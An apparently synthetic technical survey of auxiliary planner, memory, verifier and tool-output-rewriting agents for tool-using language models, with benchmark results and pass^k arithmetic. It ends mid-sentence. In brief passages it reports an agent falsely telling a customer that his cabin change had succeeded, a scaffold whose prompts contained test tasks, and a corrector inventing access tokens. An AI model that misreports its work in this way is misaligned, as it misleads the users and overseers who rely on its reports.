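# Auxiliary planner, verifier and memory agents around tool-using language models: fixed and adaptive scaffolds, and when they help

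## Tool-using agents, scaffolds and how success is counted

A language model connected to tools, meaning software functions such as a database query, a web search or a payment, is usually called an agent. It can look things up and change things as well as produce text. Companies use agents for customer support, travel booking and similar work, but agents can lose track of a rule, pick the wrong record or stop halfway through a request. A common remedy is to add auxiliary agents, which are extra model calls or simple software modules that plan, check, remember or rewrite for the model. Some developers give every model the same auxiliary agents, while others choose them to suit the model or the task. Researchers disagree about how much either approach helps, and about how much of the help comes simply from using more computation.

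### The base agent's loop

The base model is the language model whose tool use a developer wants to improve. The base agent is that model running in a plain loop: it reads the context, writes either a tool call or a reply, reads the result, and repeats. Take a customer of an online shop who wants to exchange an office chair. The shop has a written policy, and one rule in it is that an order qualifies for exchange only if its status is "delivered". (The rule comes from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations on which Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*, studied agents' errors.)

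1. The program that runs the loop assembles the context: the policy, a list of the available tools and their arguments, and the customer's message.
2. The context contains no order number, so the model writes a reply asking for one. The customer supplies it.
3. The model writes a lookup call, which names a function for fetching order details and gives the order number as its argument. The program runs the function and adds the result to the context: one office chair, status "delivered".
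4. The model compares the status with the rule, describes the exchange and asks the customer to confirm.
5. The customer agrees. The model writes a call to the function that exchanges delivered items, and the program changes the record in the database.
6. The model confirms the exchange to the customer, and the loop waits for the next message.

If the lookup had returned any status other than "delivered", the agent should have refused the request and left the order unchanged. Mishra and colleagues found an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o trying to exchange an office chair and a pet bed although the order no longer had that status. They attribute many such errors to the length of the trajectory, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and results. The trajectory grows with every step while the policy stays at the top, further and further from the point where the agent makes its decision.

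There are two common ways to get a model to call tools. In native function calling, the developer gives the model tool descriptions in a fixed format, and the model returns a structured call with a function name and arguments. In ReAct, a prompting method from 2023, the model writes brief reasoning before each action. In the example above, it might first write that the order's status is still unknown and that it should look it up next. Neither method is better for every model. Mishra and colleagues found that GPT-4o averaged 60.5% success on the retail tasks with function calling and 51.8% with ReAct. *FAMA* (Saeidi, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which solved about 20% of retail tasks with function calling and 43% with ReAct.

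The distinction has also become less sharp, because much of what ReAct prompted models to do now happens inside the model. For example, Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, ran their single agents with native function calling at the highest available reasoning effort, a setting in which a model writes hidden reasoning before it answers.

### Scaffolds, static and adaptive

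The scaffold is everything a developer builds around the base model at run time: prompts, loops, tools and auxiliary agents. The plain loop is the simplest scaffold. Because prompts are part of the scaffold, a scaffold can score well because its prompts contain test material. *TAU-bench Airline*, a leaderboard hosted at Princeton, removed one scaffold's results in December 2025 because the scaffold's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

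Saeidi and colleagues' pool of six auxiliary agents covers most of the types in use. A planner writes out the steps before the base agent acts, and a verifier accepts or rejects an action. A memory module keeps selected earlier information available. A constraint extractor lists the policy rules relevant to the current request, a tool suggester lists the relevant tools, and a tool-output reformulator rewrites long or nested results so they are easier to read.

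A static scaffold uses the same auxiliary agents for every model and task. Mishra and colleagues' Input-Reformulation Multi-Agent framework (IRMA) is an example. Each time the customer writes, IRMA adds the customer's earlier messages, a checklist of rules and a short list of suitable tools to the base agent's input. It always uses the same three modules, although their output varies and the checklist module returns "None" if the customer is only answering a question.

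In an adaptive scaffold, the choice of auxiliary agents varies with the model, domain, task or current step. FAMA, the Failure-Aware Meta-Agentic framework of Saeidi and colleagues, first runs the base agent alone, sorts its failed attempts into four kinds, and then switches on only the auxiliary agents that address the main kinds. They developed it because IRMA helped some of the open-weight models they tried it on and made others worse.

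Auxiliary agents leave the whole job with one base agent, which talks to the customer and calls the tools. They only shape what it reads or check what it does. A team that divides a job into parallel parts might instead send five agents to search five groups of documents for one research question and merge what they find. Names in the literature don't reliably distinguish the two designs, since Mishra and colleagues call IRMA "multi-agent" although only one of its agents acts on the database.

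Customer service tasks leave little to divide among agents, because there is one customer and one conversation. Yang and Shi point out that in a team of independent agents, each would need a separate conversation with the same person. They tested a design between such a team and a single-agent system, in which one model does the whole task in one context. In their design, an orchestrator plans and talks to the customer, a database agent makes all the tool calls, and a policy advisor interprets the rules. The single-agent system is the baseline for all such designs. Extra calls use more tokens and take more time, so a fair comparison also needs matched budgets.

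### The benchmarks

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) contains 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A second language model plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the state that a correct solution would have produced. The agent may conduct the conversation in any way, but it fails the task if the records are wrong, however fluent its replies.

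*Impatient Users Confuse AI Agents* (He, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a failed run that a grader might well have passed after reading only the agent's closing message, without checking the records. A customer wanted all of his business-class bookings moved to economy. The agent sent an update for one reservation with the cabin field still set to "business", then told him that the change to economy had gone through and that he had saved $6,594.

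Yang and Shi note that an agent that does nothing passes some tasks in the original τ-bench, because those tasks reportedly require no change to the database and include no check on the agent's reply.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) kept the airline and retail domains and added a telecom domain in which the customer also has tools. The agent can look up an account or enable roaming, but only the customer can switch off airplane mode, so the agent has to talk the customer through it. The 114 telecom tasks combine small faults, such as a disabled data connection, and the evaluator checks whether the phone or account ends up in the required state. Guiding the customer accounted for much of the difficulty. When Barres and colleagues gave the agent all the tools and removed the customer, average success was 18 points higher for GPT-4.1 and 25 points higher for o4-mini, both OpenAI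 models.

τ-trait, the benchmark of He and colleagues, makes the simulated customer impatient, confused, skeptical or incoherent. They do this by adding a fixed direction to the internal activations of the model that plays the customer. Instructions in a prompt had proved too weak for the purpose: the trait faded in 94% of the conversations that relied on them. The benchmark covers airline and retail and adds 35 tasks in telecom and telehealth. (Its telecom domain is separate from the one in τ²-bench, and the customer holds no tools in it.) Averaged over the four traits, GPT-4o's success fell by 28% in retail but only by about 6% in airline.

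*ACEBench* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2025) has three categories of tasks. "Normal" covers basic tool calls, "Special" covers ambiguous or incomplete instructions, and "Agent" covers simulated conversations over several turns. The documentation for the version in EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, lists 1,023 English and 1,017 Chinese samples. The agent tasks run on simulated phone, food-delivery and travel services, and the main score again depends on the final state.

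GAIA and HotpotQA are question-answering benchmarks that involve no customer or policy. GAIA's questions, written for a general assistant, have short, checkable answers, but reaching them may take web browsing, file reading and calculation. HotpotQA's questions require combining facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Both benchmarks test finding and combining information, so results on them may not carry over to an agent that has to obey rules and change records.

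### Average success and pass^k

An agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, because models generate text partly at random and the simulated customer's wording varies. Researchers therefore run each task several times. The simplest summary is the average success rate, written pass^1. Yao and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, pass^k, the probability that k independent attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over tasks.

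Suppose an agent attempts each task n times and succeeds c times on a given task. There are C(n,k) ways to pick k of the n runs, and C(c,k) of them contain only successes. The estimate is then

pass^k = the average over all tasks of C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(c,k) is zero if k is larger than c. For a task with 3 successes in 5 runs:

- k = 1 gives 3/5 = 0.6
- k = 2 gives 3/10 = 0.3
- k = 3 gives 1/10 = 0.1

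For k = 4 and k = 5 the result is zero, as there are only three successes to pick from.

A similar-looking measure, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The same record of 3 successes in 5 attempts gives a pass@2 of 0.9, because only one of the ten possible pairs of attempts consists of two failures. Pass@k rises with k while pass^k falls, so a reader who confuses them will mistake an erratic agent for a reliable one.

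Two agents with the same pass^1 of 60% can differ in how consistently they solve each task. The first always solves the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, while the second solves every task in exactly three of five attempts. The table adds a third agent, which has an independent 60% chance of success on every attempt at every task. Its row gives expected values, because by luck it would solve some tasks in all five attempts.

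| Agent | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^3 | pass^4 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same 60% of tasks | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Solves every task exactly 3 times in 5 | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Has a 60% chance on every attempt | 60% | 36% | 22% | 13% | 8% |

Average success is the share of requests that an agent completes. Reliability concerns whether a company can hand over a particular kind of request without monitoring the agent. The company can do this with the first agent for the 60% of tasks that it always solves, and send the rest to human staff. It cannot safely let the second agent handle any request unsupervised.

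The two agents also need different remedies. The first lacks something that its failed tasks require, so more attempts will not help. The second solves every task on some attempts, so a component that made it more consistent, or that caught bad attempts before they changed the database, could in principle raise its score substantially. Retrying is a poor substitute in customer service, because the first attempt may already have cancelled a customer's flight.

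Real agents fall between these extremes. Yang and Shi ran a plain single agent on Google's Gemini 3 Flash three times through the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench. Its pass^1 was 80.7%, and it solved 37 tasks all three times, for a pass^3 of 74.0%. If every task had had the same independent chance of success, pass^3 would have been about 53%, so the failures were concentrated in certain tasks.

An auxiliary agent can make success less consistent across repeated runs while barely changing the average, so comparing only averages can miss the harm. With Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, Saeidi and colleagues measured an airline pass^1 of 32% for ReAct and 30% for IRMA. The pass^5 scores were 26% and 12%, meaning that ReAct solved 13 of the 50 tasks in all five runs and IRMA solved 6. This result covers one model in one domain, and a difference of seven tasks is small.

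The simulated customer also affects these numbers. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues found that success on τ-bench retail tasks varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer. Barres and colleagues had annotators read conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. In 13% of the airline conversations, the customer made an error serious enough to prevent a solution. If such errors occurred at random, even a flawless agent would have a pass^5 of only about 50%.

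## Memory, rule lists, tool suggestions and rewritten tool outputs

Some auxiliary agents change what the base agent reads before it acts. This can improve the base agent's performance if the new text contains what it needs at that moment, and worsen it if the text is wrong, incomplete or distracting.

### How IRMA rewrites a customer's message

IRMA grew out of a study of GPT-4o's failures, in which Mishra and colleagues read its τ-bench conversations, with up to five attempts per task. In the attempt with the office chair and the pet bed, the customer also wanted to return a water bottle from the same order. The shop's policy contained every rule the agent needed, but the agent processed the return first. Under the policy, this changed the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", which made the exchange impossible.

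Mishra and colleagues first tested a remedy by having prompt engineers rewrite customers' messages by hand, adding policy rules and information about tools. They say that the agent completed the tasks in most cases when given the rewritten messages, but they give no success rate. The engineers may also have known from the earlier failures what the agent was likely to miss, which an automatic system would not know.

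IRMA automates the rewriting. With the customer above, the first turn might go like this:

1. The customer asks to return the water bottle and to exchange the chair and the pet bed for cheaper versions.
2. The memory module adds this message to a stored list of everything the customer has written. The module is ordinary code and makes no model call.
3. The constraint extractor, a separate model call, writes a checklist of the policy rules that bear on the request. The list might include confirming the customer's identity, the requirement that the order be delivered, and the change of status that follows a return.
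4. The tool suggester, another model call, lists a few relevant tools with a line of explanation for each, such as the functions for looking up an order and exchanging delivered items.
5. A program puts the three outputs into labeled blocks and adds them to the customer's message.
6. The base agent reads the whole package and either calls a tool or replies.

IRMA has no correction loop. Once the base agent has chosen an action, no other component checks it or sends it back.

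The base agent also gets different instructions, which Mishra and colleagues call FACT (Follow-up Question Acting). Under FACT, the agent should ask for missing information before it calls a tool, refuse placeholder values such as "123456", and point out conflicts between what the customer says and what is in the database. For example, if a customer wants refunds for three passengers and the reservation lists two, the agent should ask about the difference. The agent should also choose only from the suggested tools, so if the suggester leaves out a tool that the task requires, an agent that follows FACT can't finish the task.

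### IRMA's results with GPT-4o

Averaged over five runs, IRMA's overall pass^1 was 52.75%, against 51.4% for GPT-4o with plain function calling. IRMA did worse in retail (58.3% against 60.5%) and better in airline (47.2% against 42.4%). The 47.2% is probably a misprint. Mishra and colleagues' detailed results give 45.2%, which also fits the leads over other methods that they quote in their text. With 45.2%, IRMA's overall lead would be less than half a point.

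Even that small lead depends on weighting the airline and retail domains equally, although airline has 50 tasks and retail has 115. If every task counts equally, function calling is slightly ahead, at 55.0% against 54.3%.

The difference in reliability is much larger. IRMA solved 15 airline tasks in all five runs (a pass^5 of 30.0%), while function calling solved 10 (20.0%). In retail, IRMA solved 43 tasks in all five runs (37.4%) and function calling solved 30 (26.1%). IRMA's average success rate in retail was slightly lower, but its successes were more concentrated on the same tasks.

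Mishra and colleagues' headline figure for IRMA is a larger pass^5 lead of 12.7 points, measured after removing tasks with wrong reference answers or in which the simulated customer had departed from its instructions. They conclude from the wider lead that IRMA handles noisy tasks better than other methods do. The task counts implied by their percentages don't support this, because the percentage gap grew as a result of dividing by fewer tasks. In retail, IRMA solved 43 tasks in all five runs and function calling solved 30, both before and after the removal. In airline, IRMA's count fell from 15 to 14, while function calling's stayed at 10.

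These are 2025 results on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and they may not hold for current models. Mishra and colleagues also tested the smaller GPT-4o-mini on the airline tasks. IRMA averaged 20.8% and function calling 23.6%, but IRMA had the higher pass^5, at 6% (three tasks) against 2% (one task). The effect varied more on the open-weight models that Saeidi and colleagues tested. With Qwen3-14B on airline tasks, IRMA averaged 36.4% and ReAct 18.4%, but with Qwen3-32B on retail tasks, IRMA averaged 26.9% and ReAct 38.0%.

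### What each part contributes

Mishra and colleagues also ran every combination of the three modules on the airline tasks. The table lists these results alongside those for plain function calling and for a version of IRMA that keeps all three modules but replaces the FACT instructions with a standard ReAct prompt.

| Modules around GPT-4o | pass^1 | pass^5 | Tasks solved in all five runs (of 50) |
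|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain function calling) | 42.4% | 20% | 10 |
| Memory | 41.6% | 16% | 8 |
| Rule checklist | 41.6% | 14% | 7 |
| Tool suggestions | 42.4% | 10% | 5 |
| Memory and checklist | 42.8% | 22% | 11 |
| Memory and tool suggestions | 44.8% | 12% | 6 |
| Checklist and tool suggestions | 38.0% | 16% | 8 |
| All three | 45.2% | 30% | 15 |
| All three, with a ReAct prompt | 40.0% | 22% | 11 |

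No module used alone improved on plain function calling. At pass^5, only one of the six partial combinations did, and by a single task. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the modules complement one another, since one addresses forgetting the request, another breaking a rule, and the third picking the wrong tool. That may be right, but differences of a few tasks out of 50 could also be due to chance. The evidence that all three are necessary comes from one model in one domain.

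Tool suggestions alone had the lowest pass^5. A likely reason is the instruction to use only the suggested tools. The suggester writes its list from the customer's message, so the list can't account for what later lookups return. But with memory and a checklist in place, adding the suggestions raised the number of consistently solved tasks from 11 to 15.

The prompt mattered as much as any module. When ReAct instructions replaced FACT, the number fell from 15 back to 11, even though the agent received the same memory, rules and suggestions. But when Mishra and colleagues combined FACT with GPT-4o's native function calling, performance fell by 12%.

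IRMA's successful conversations were shorter than those of function calling, by about three turns in retail and one in airline. But in Saeidi and colleagues' measurements with Qwen3-32B on airline tasks, IRMA generated an average of 3,511 tokens per task and took 150 seconds, compared with 1,149 tokens and 60 seconds for ReAct. The auxiliary agents generated about half of IRMA's tokens.

Rule and tool extractors can also help before deployment. *CAST* (2026), a method for training tool-calling agents, uses one agent to retrieve the rules relevant to a step and another to identify the candidate tools. Other agents use this information to check the step for invented facts, broken rules and wrong tools, and the step gets a positive label only if they find none. The extractors' output informs the training labels, and the base agent does not have to read it during a conversation.

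### Memory, from stored messages to searchable stores

The simplest memory module, like IRMA's, stores the customer's own words. Saeidi and colleagues' version keeps only the last K messages, and the best K depends mainly on the domain. Storing messages verbatim avoids distorting what the customer said. But the module holds no tool results, so it can't show the agent that an order's status has changed. If K is small, it may also drop the original request.

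Tool results usually take up much more of the context than the customer's messages do. Observation masking removes or condenses the older results but keeps the agent's past reasoning and actions. Alternatively, a model can summarize the older part of the trajectory. Masking can remove a fact that the agent will need later. A summary can keep that fact, but it requires an extra call and the summarizer may get it wrong. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) compared the two approaches and found masking as efficient as summarization.

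*Less Context, Better Agents* (Lodha, Pahlavikhah Varnosfaderani and colleagues, 2026), a later experiment, found a clear benefit from adding a summary. It used OpenAI's GPT-5 to enter hotel receipts in Microsoft's business software. The agent had to split each receipt into items, such as the room rate and taxes, until the unassigned amount was exactly zero. The receipts had 4 to 23 items, and each result from the software contained 500 to 3,000 tokens of form data. One receipt listed "Hotel Tax" twice, at $6.82 and $10.23. An agent that mistook the second charge for a duplicate would leave $10.23 unassigned and fail the task.

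They compared three ways of managing the context on the same 50 receipts, with five runs each:

| What the agent could read | Receipts completed | Tokens for all 50 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full history | 71.0% | 1.48 million | 14.6 |
| The last five tool calls and results | 79.0% | 0.54 million | 5.4 |
| The last five, plus a short summary | 91.6% | 0.55 million | 5.8 |

Before each step, a program counts the tool results in the context. If there are more than five, it removes the oldest ones together with the calls that produced them. In the third version, a model also summarizes the three most recently removed messages, noting which forms the agent opened and what data it entered. The summary takes the place of the first removed message.

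Removing most of the history raised success and cut the number of tokens by almost two-thirds. The old form data apparently hurt performance, perhaps because an outdated balance looks much like the current one. The summary then helped the agent keep track of what it had already entered. The agent also kept the original task message, which listed every item on the receipt, because the program removes only tool calls and their results. A window of five calls would be riskier in a task where an early lookup returns a fact the agent needs later.

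Lodha and colleagues present their result as strong evidence for one kind of office work and do not claim it holds generally. In a customer service conversation, for example, the customer can change the request halfway through. Memory's average effect across combinations of components has also been less favorable than these figures.

The most elaborate designs keep information in a store outside the context. The agent or a separate module writes notes to the store, and the system later searches it and copies relevant notes back into the context. *Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) describes several versions in its review of earlier work. MemGPT moves information between the context and external storage, much as an operating system moves data between memory and disk. A-Mem organizes its notes in an index that changes as new ones arrive. ReMe keeps a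 record of procedures, and it substantially improved the performance of the small model Qwen3-8B on a benchmark of everyday app tasks.

A memory store is useful when the agent needs facts or methods from earlier sessions, or when the material is too long for any context window. It also adds a way for the agent to fail, because a note helps only if the search finds it. Lodha and colleagues argue that their agent needed no store because what mattered was the current state of the form. Many customer service tasks probably don't need one either, since they last for one conversation.

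### A summarizer and a corrector for a small model

McClendon and colleagues tested a summarizer together with a component that corrects the agent's code. They used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, without changing its weights. The benchmark, AppWorld, has nine simulated apps with a total of 457 functions, which the agent calls by writing short Python programs. Everything ran on one graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory, which could hold the model either at full precision with a context of 12,000 tokens or in a compressed 4-bit form with a context of about 32,000.

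The plain model failed almost every task, and its mistakes often led to further mistakes. It would call a function without reading the documentation, get the arguments wrong and then guess at new ones. The failed attempts filled the context until the model lost its access token and had to spend more steps logging in again.

The scaffold calls the same model in three roles, each with a different view of the task:

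- **The summarizer** reads the history once it exceeds 6,000 tokens or 24,000 characters. It leaves the first 26 and the last 6 messages as they are and condenses those in between. It must copy access tokens and earlier function outputs exactly.
- **The main agent** reads the shortened history and the latest result, and writes the next piece of code.
- **The corrector** reads the proposed code, the documentation for the functions in it and, if the previous step failed, the error. It then writes a corrected version. It never sees the conversation, so that it won't repeat the main agent's mistaken assumptions.

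At full precision, the scaffold raised the share of completed tasks from 5.4% (9 of 168) to 8.9% (15 of 168). With the compressed model, the share rose from 3.0% (5 tasks) to 5.9% (10 tasks). McClendon and colleagues describe this as roughly doubling performance, but the evidence for an improvement is weak because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (2.8–9.9% and 5.5–14.2% at full precision) and each task had only one attempt. For comparison, GPT-4o completed 48.8% of the same tasks in the benchmark's original evaluation.

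When tested with only the corrector, the compressed model completed 8 tasks, so the corrector accounts for three of the five added tasks and the summarizer for the other two. At full precision, all of the gain came from the easiest third of the tasks.

Task failures from errors in function arguments fell from 29 to 15, as one would expect when the corrector is given the documentation. Failures from planning errors rose from 43 to 54. McClendon and colleagues think that the scaffold removed mechanical mistakes and so exposed existing weaknesses in planning.

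Without the history, the corrector also sometimes invented an access token or user ID on the hardest tasks because it couldn't see the real one. The compressed model went from completing one hard task to completing none, a change too small to measure the harm. McClendon and colleagues suggest giving the corrector a few verified facts from the history, but they have not tested this.

### Rewriting what tools return

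A tool-output reformulator rewrites the raw results that tools return, which are often deeply nested JSON records. A hotel search might return thousands of lines of prices, policies and room details. If the customer asked for rooms under $150 with free cancellation, the reformulator could return only the matching rooms and their prices.

Realistic tasks often produce long tool results. In *The Tool Decathlon* (2025), a benchmark built on real software tools, between 15% and 35% of trajectories contained an overlong result, depending on the model. Most models succeeded less often on those trajectories, even though many of the tasks were logically simple, such as comparing prices.

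There is little direct evidence that a reformulator helps a complete agent. Saeidi and colleagues included one in their pool for agents that miscount items, copy the wrong price or attribute a detail to the wrong record. Their selection method did not choose it for any model. For Qwen3-14B, they also tried three combinations that included it, and all three did worse than the set the method chose. But those combinations differed from the chosen set in other ways too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the reformulator's effect.

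There is better evidence for the step on its own. In *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 1,298 questions about real tool results. The results averaged 24,000 to 74,000 characters, depending on the tool. Some questions asked for a single value, while others required filtering or combining records, such as listing every hotel with free parking. The best models answered only about three-quarters correctly. Accuracy generally fell as the results grew from 10,000 to 80,000 tokens, by 7% for GPT-4o and 91% for Mistral-large.

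One study compared having a model read a tool result and answer directly with having it write a short Python program to extract the answer. Writing a program was more accurate overall for 13 of the 15 models, and for all 15 when the question required filtering or combining records. For looking up a single value, 10 models did better by reading. A description of the data format helped every model write better programs.

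*Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)* (2026), IBM's set of components for agents, includes a reformulator of this kind. It has a model write a short Python function, runs the function on the tool result and passes only the output to the agent. The function counts and filters exactly, which models do unreliably when they read the result themselves. The function can still be wrong if the model misunderstands the question or the data. In one of Kate and colleagues' examples, the prices were stored as text beginning with "USD", which a program expecting plain numbers would not handle.

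Kate and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect reformulator could improve accuracy. They used the known solution to each question to cut the tool result down to the relevant part, leaving about a twelfth of the text. Accuracy rose by 8 to 38 points, depending on the model. These gains are an upper limit, because a real reformulator has to decide what is relevant without knowing the answer. They did not test whether the gains carry over to an agent completing whole tasks, and their models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are now dated.

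### What a shorter result can leave out

A reformulator can remove a fact the agent needs. Kate and colleagues left text summaries and passage retrieval out of their main comparison because these methods lost information in early trials, particularly about which details belonged to which record. The agent may not be able to notice such a loss, because it sees only the rewritten version.

*Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied omissions of this kind in a research assistant for a historical archive. The archive held 4,772 documents indexed under 1920, but one search tool returned at most 20 and introduced them with the words "Found 20 document(s)". An agent reading this could easily tell a user that the archive had only 20 such documents. Ordinary formatting code produced the text, but a model that rewrites tool results could drop a total or a warning in the same way.

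Jeffries gave three current models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro) the same tool results in two wordings, one defective and one complete. The complete wording stated how much the tool had searched, how many matches it had left out, or which figures were estimates. It reduced unsupported claims by 62 to 92 percentage points for these three kinds of defect. The complete wording also included some instructions on how to use the information, so the added facts may not account for the whole effect.

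A fourth defect was much harder to fix. Documents and page scans were numbered separately, and agents asked for a scan number often gave a document number instead. They still made such errors in 94% of answers after the tool's output labeled the number as a document number.

Checking the answer is a weak safeguard if the checker reads the same text as the agent. For the first three kinds of defect, Jeffries had three models judge whether the tool's output supported a set of false answers. They accepted the answers in all 90 judgments when the wording was defective and rejected them in all 90 when it was complete. A reformulator should therefore pass on limits, totals and doubts along with the data, and the system should keep the original result available to the agent or a verifier.

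Developers can also change what a tool returns. This requires no extra model call during a conversation, and it can add useful information as well as remove clutter. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read records of earlier attempts and then edit the tools' descriptions and code. For example, one telecom tool returned a customer's data usage and plan limit, so the agent had to work out whether any data remained. An edited version could also return the remaining amount.

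The edited tools were tested with GPT-4.1 on a corrected version of τ²-Bench, with 30 runs of each held-out task. Success rose by 7.25 points in telecom, a statistically significant gain. It rose by a similar amount in airline and fell slightly in retail, but neither change was significant. When the coding agent could edit only the tool descriptions, success was substantially lower in airline and telecom, which suggests that the changes to tool outputs mattered. However, the restricted agent also started without the earlier attempts in its prompt, though it could still open them as files, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing outputs.

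### Renaming tools to suit a small model

The names and descriptions of tools are part of the agent's input too. Small models sometimes call nonexistent tools with plausible names, probably because similar names appeared in their training data. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) changed the tool names to fit the model. Their method, PA-Tool, runs once before deployment and requires no training.

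PA-Tool shows the model a description of a tool or argument and asks for a name 32 times, with some randomness. It then gives each suggestion a score, which Lee and colleagues call its peakedness. The score is the number of other suggestions that differ from it by no more than a set number of single-character edits:

score of a name = number of other suggestions within 0.2 × L edits

Here L is the length of the longest suggestion. PA-Tool picks the name with the highest score and breaks ties by choosing the name closest to the one the model produces with no randomness.

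Suppose a model makes five suggestions for a weather tool: get_weather twice, then getWeather, city_forecast and weather_lookup. The longest has 14 characters, so the limit is 2.8 edits. Turning get_weather into getWeather takes two edits, removing the underscore and capitalizing the "w", so the first three suggestions score 2 each and the others score 0. If the model writes get_weather when there is no randomness, PA-Tool chooses that name. A table then translates between the new names and the originals, so the tools' code stays the same.

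The gains were often large on tests of choosing the right tool. With Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 58.1% to 68.6% on RoTBench, and from 78.7% to 88.3% on MetaTool questions that required more than one tool. Calls to plausible but nonexistent tools fell by 80% on MetaTool. However, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the same MetaTool questions fell from 75.1% to 72.6%. Gains were generally smaller for larger models, which make this kind of mistake less often.

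The effect on whole conversations was much smaller. Lee and colleagues ran four small models through the τ-bench retail tasks five times. Success rates rose from 9.7% to 11.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 6.8% to 9.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 4.5% to 5.6% for Llama-3.2-3B and from 3.7% to 3.8% for Qwen2.5-3B. In Llama-3.1-8B's conversations, errors from misremembered names fell only from 115 to 98. A model this weak also fails most retail tasks for other reasons, so calling the right tool more often helps it complete only a few more.

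A developer can also prevent invalid calls by restricting the model to tool names from the list, which is sometimes more effective than renaming. On RoTBench, this restriction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1%, while renaming raised it to 55.2%. On MetaTool, the restriction had mixed results, and combining it with renaming improved most scores. The restriction guarantees that the tool exists, but the model can still choose the wrong one, and a clearer name may help with that choice.

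## Planners

A planner with the shop's policy in its context might have helped the customer with the water bottle, the chair and the pet bed by putting the exchange before the return. But a planner usually writes its steps before any tool has returned a result, so its plan can't account for the order's actual status. Designs differ in how they deal with this problem and in whether the planning agent also calls the tools.

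### A plan written once

In the simplest design, one model call writes the whole plan and a separate run carries it out. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested a version called planner-then-executor:

1. The planner reads the question. It has no tools. Its instructions tell it to write a detailed list of steps, repeat any requirements about the format of the answer, and leave the answering to the executor.
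2. A program starts the same model again with a fresh prompt and gives it the plan and the tools.
3. The executor follows the plan and returns an answer.

The executor starts with a short context but depends on what the planner wrote down. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) describes a variant in which each step goes to its own ReAct-style executor, which may also receive the full plan and summaries of the earlier steps. If a summary omits a reservation number, the next executor has to look it up again or guess.

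A fixed plan also becomes outdated when an early step fails or returns something unexpected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, therefore recommends fixed plans for well-defined tasks with a known set of tools, where planning once takes less computation than reasoning at every step. It recommends ReAct for exploratory tasks.

Writing a whole plan is harder for a model than choosing the next step. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on both, with another model judging the answers, and all 12 did worse on whole plans. The gap was small for GPT-5 (74.5% correct on whole plans against 77.4% on next steps) and large for the older GPT-4o (19.5% against 57.6%). The two sets of tasks were different, but whole plans were also harder in a comparison on 300 matched cases. Whole plans more often broke a stated constraint or relied on invented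 facts.

A plan may also call for tools that don't exist, because the planner isn't always given a list of the executor's tools. The planner's instructions in Starace's experiment don't include one, and the orchestrator in Yang and Shi's customer service tests didn't receive the tool definitions.

A long list of tools can also make planning harder, especially when the model must write the whole plan in advance. Sun and colleagues added two to ten irrelevant tools that resembled the useful ones. GPT-5's share of correct whole plans fell by 22 percentage points, while its share of correct next steps fell by less than 7. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drops were about 12 points and 1 point. A model writing a whole plan must choose every tool correctly without feedback, and one wrong choice can spoil the steps that depend on it. Weaker models lost little, but they had written few correct plans to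 begin with.

A good plan is of little use if the executor ignores it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, gave plans to ordinary ReAct agents built on three open-weight models. A program then checked whether each agent had carried out the steps in order, allowing for extra actions in between. On simulated household tasks, web tasks from the Mind2Web benchmark and software repairs, the agents followed the plan in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. On the household tasks, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. These figures are approximate because the program's verdicts agreed only modestly with two human annotators, who agreed with each other about as modestly.

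Putting a plan in the context made little difference to success rates, which rose in six of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, fell in the other six, and never changed by more than 4.4 points. On the household tasks, a judge's rating of a plan barely predicted whether the agent would succeed. The agents may have been right to depart from the plan in some cases, because an agent that finds a drawer empty should look elsewhere whatever the plan says.

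### A plan revised along the way

Starace's other planning scaffold, planner-actor-rater, lets the planner respond to results. The planner reads the question and everything the actor and rater have written so far, and writes a short list of next steps. The actor, which has the tools, carries them out and submits an answer. The rater accepts the answer or sends it back with a reason, and if it is sent back, the planner revises the list.

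This planner is less likely to work from outdated assumptions, but the shared record keeps growing. Most attempts that failed by exceeding a model's context limit were runs of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, in this scaffold.

Replanning too often can also hurt performance. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) varied how often Llama-3.3-70B wrote a new plan in two games, a search through a partly hidden network and a simplified version of Minecraft. In both games, the model did best at an intermediate frequency and worse when it planned at every step or never. In the network game, planning at every step led to the most backtracking, apparently because each new plan could send the agent in a different direction.

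Paglieri and colleagues describe the trade-off with a simple rule. An agent should replan when

expected gain from a new plan > cost of tokens + cost of delay + cost of instability

and they model the last term as

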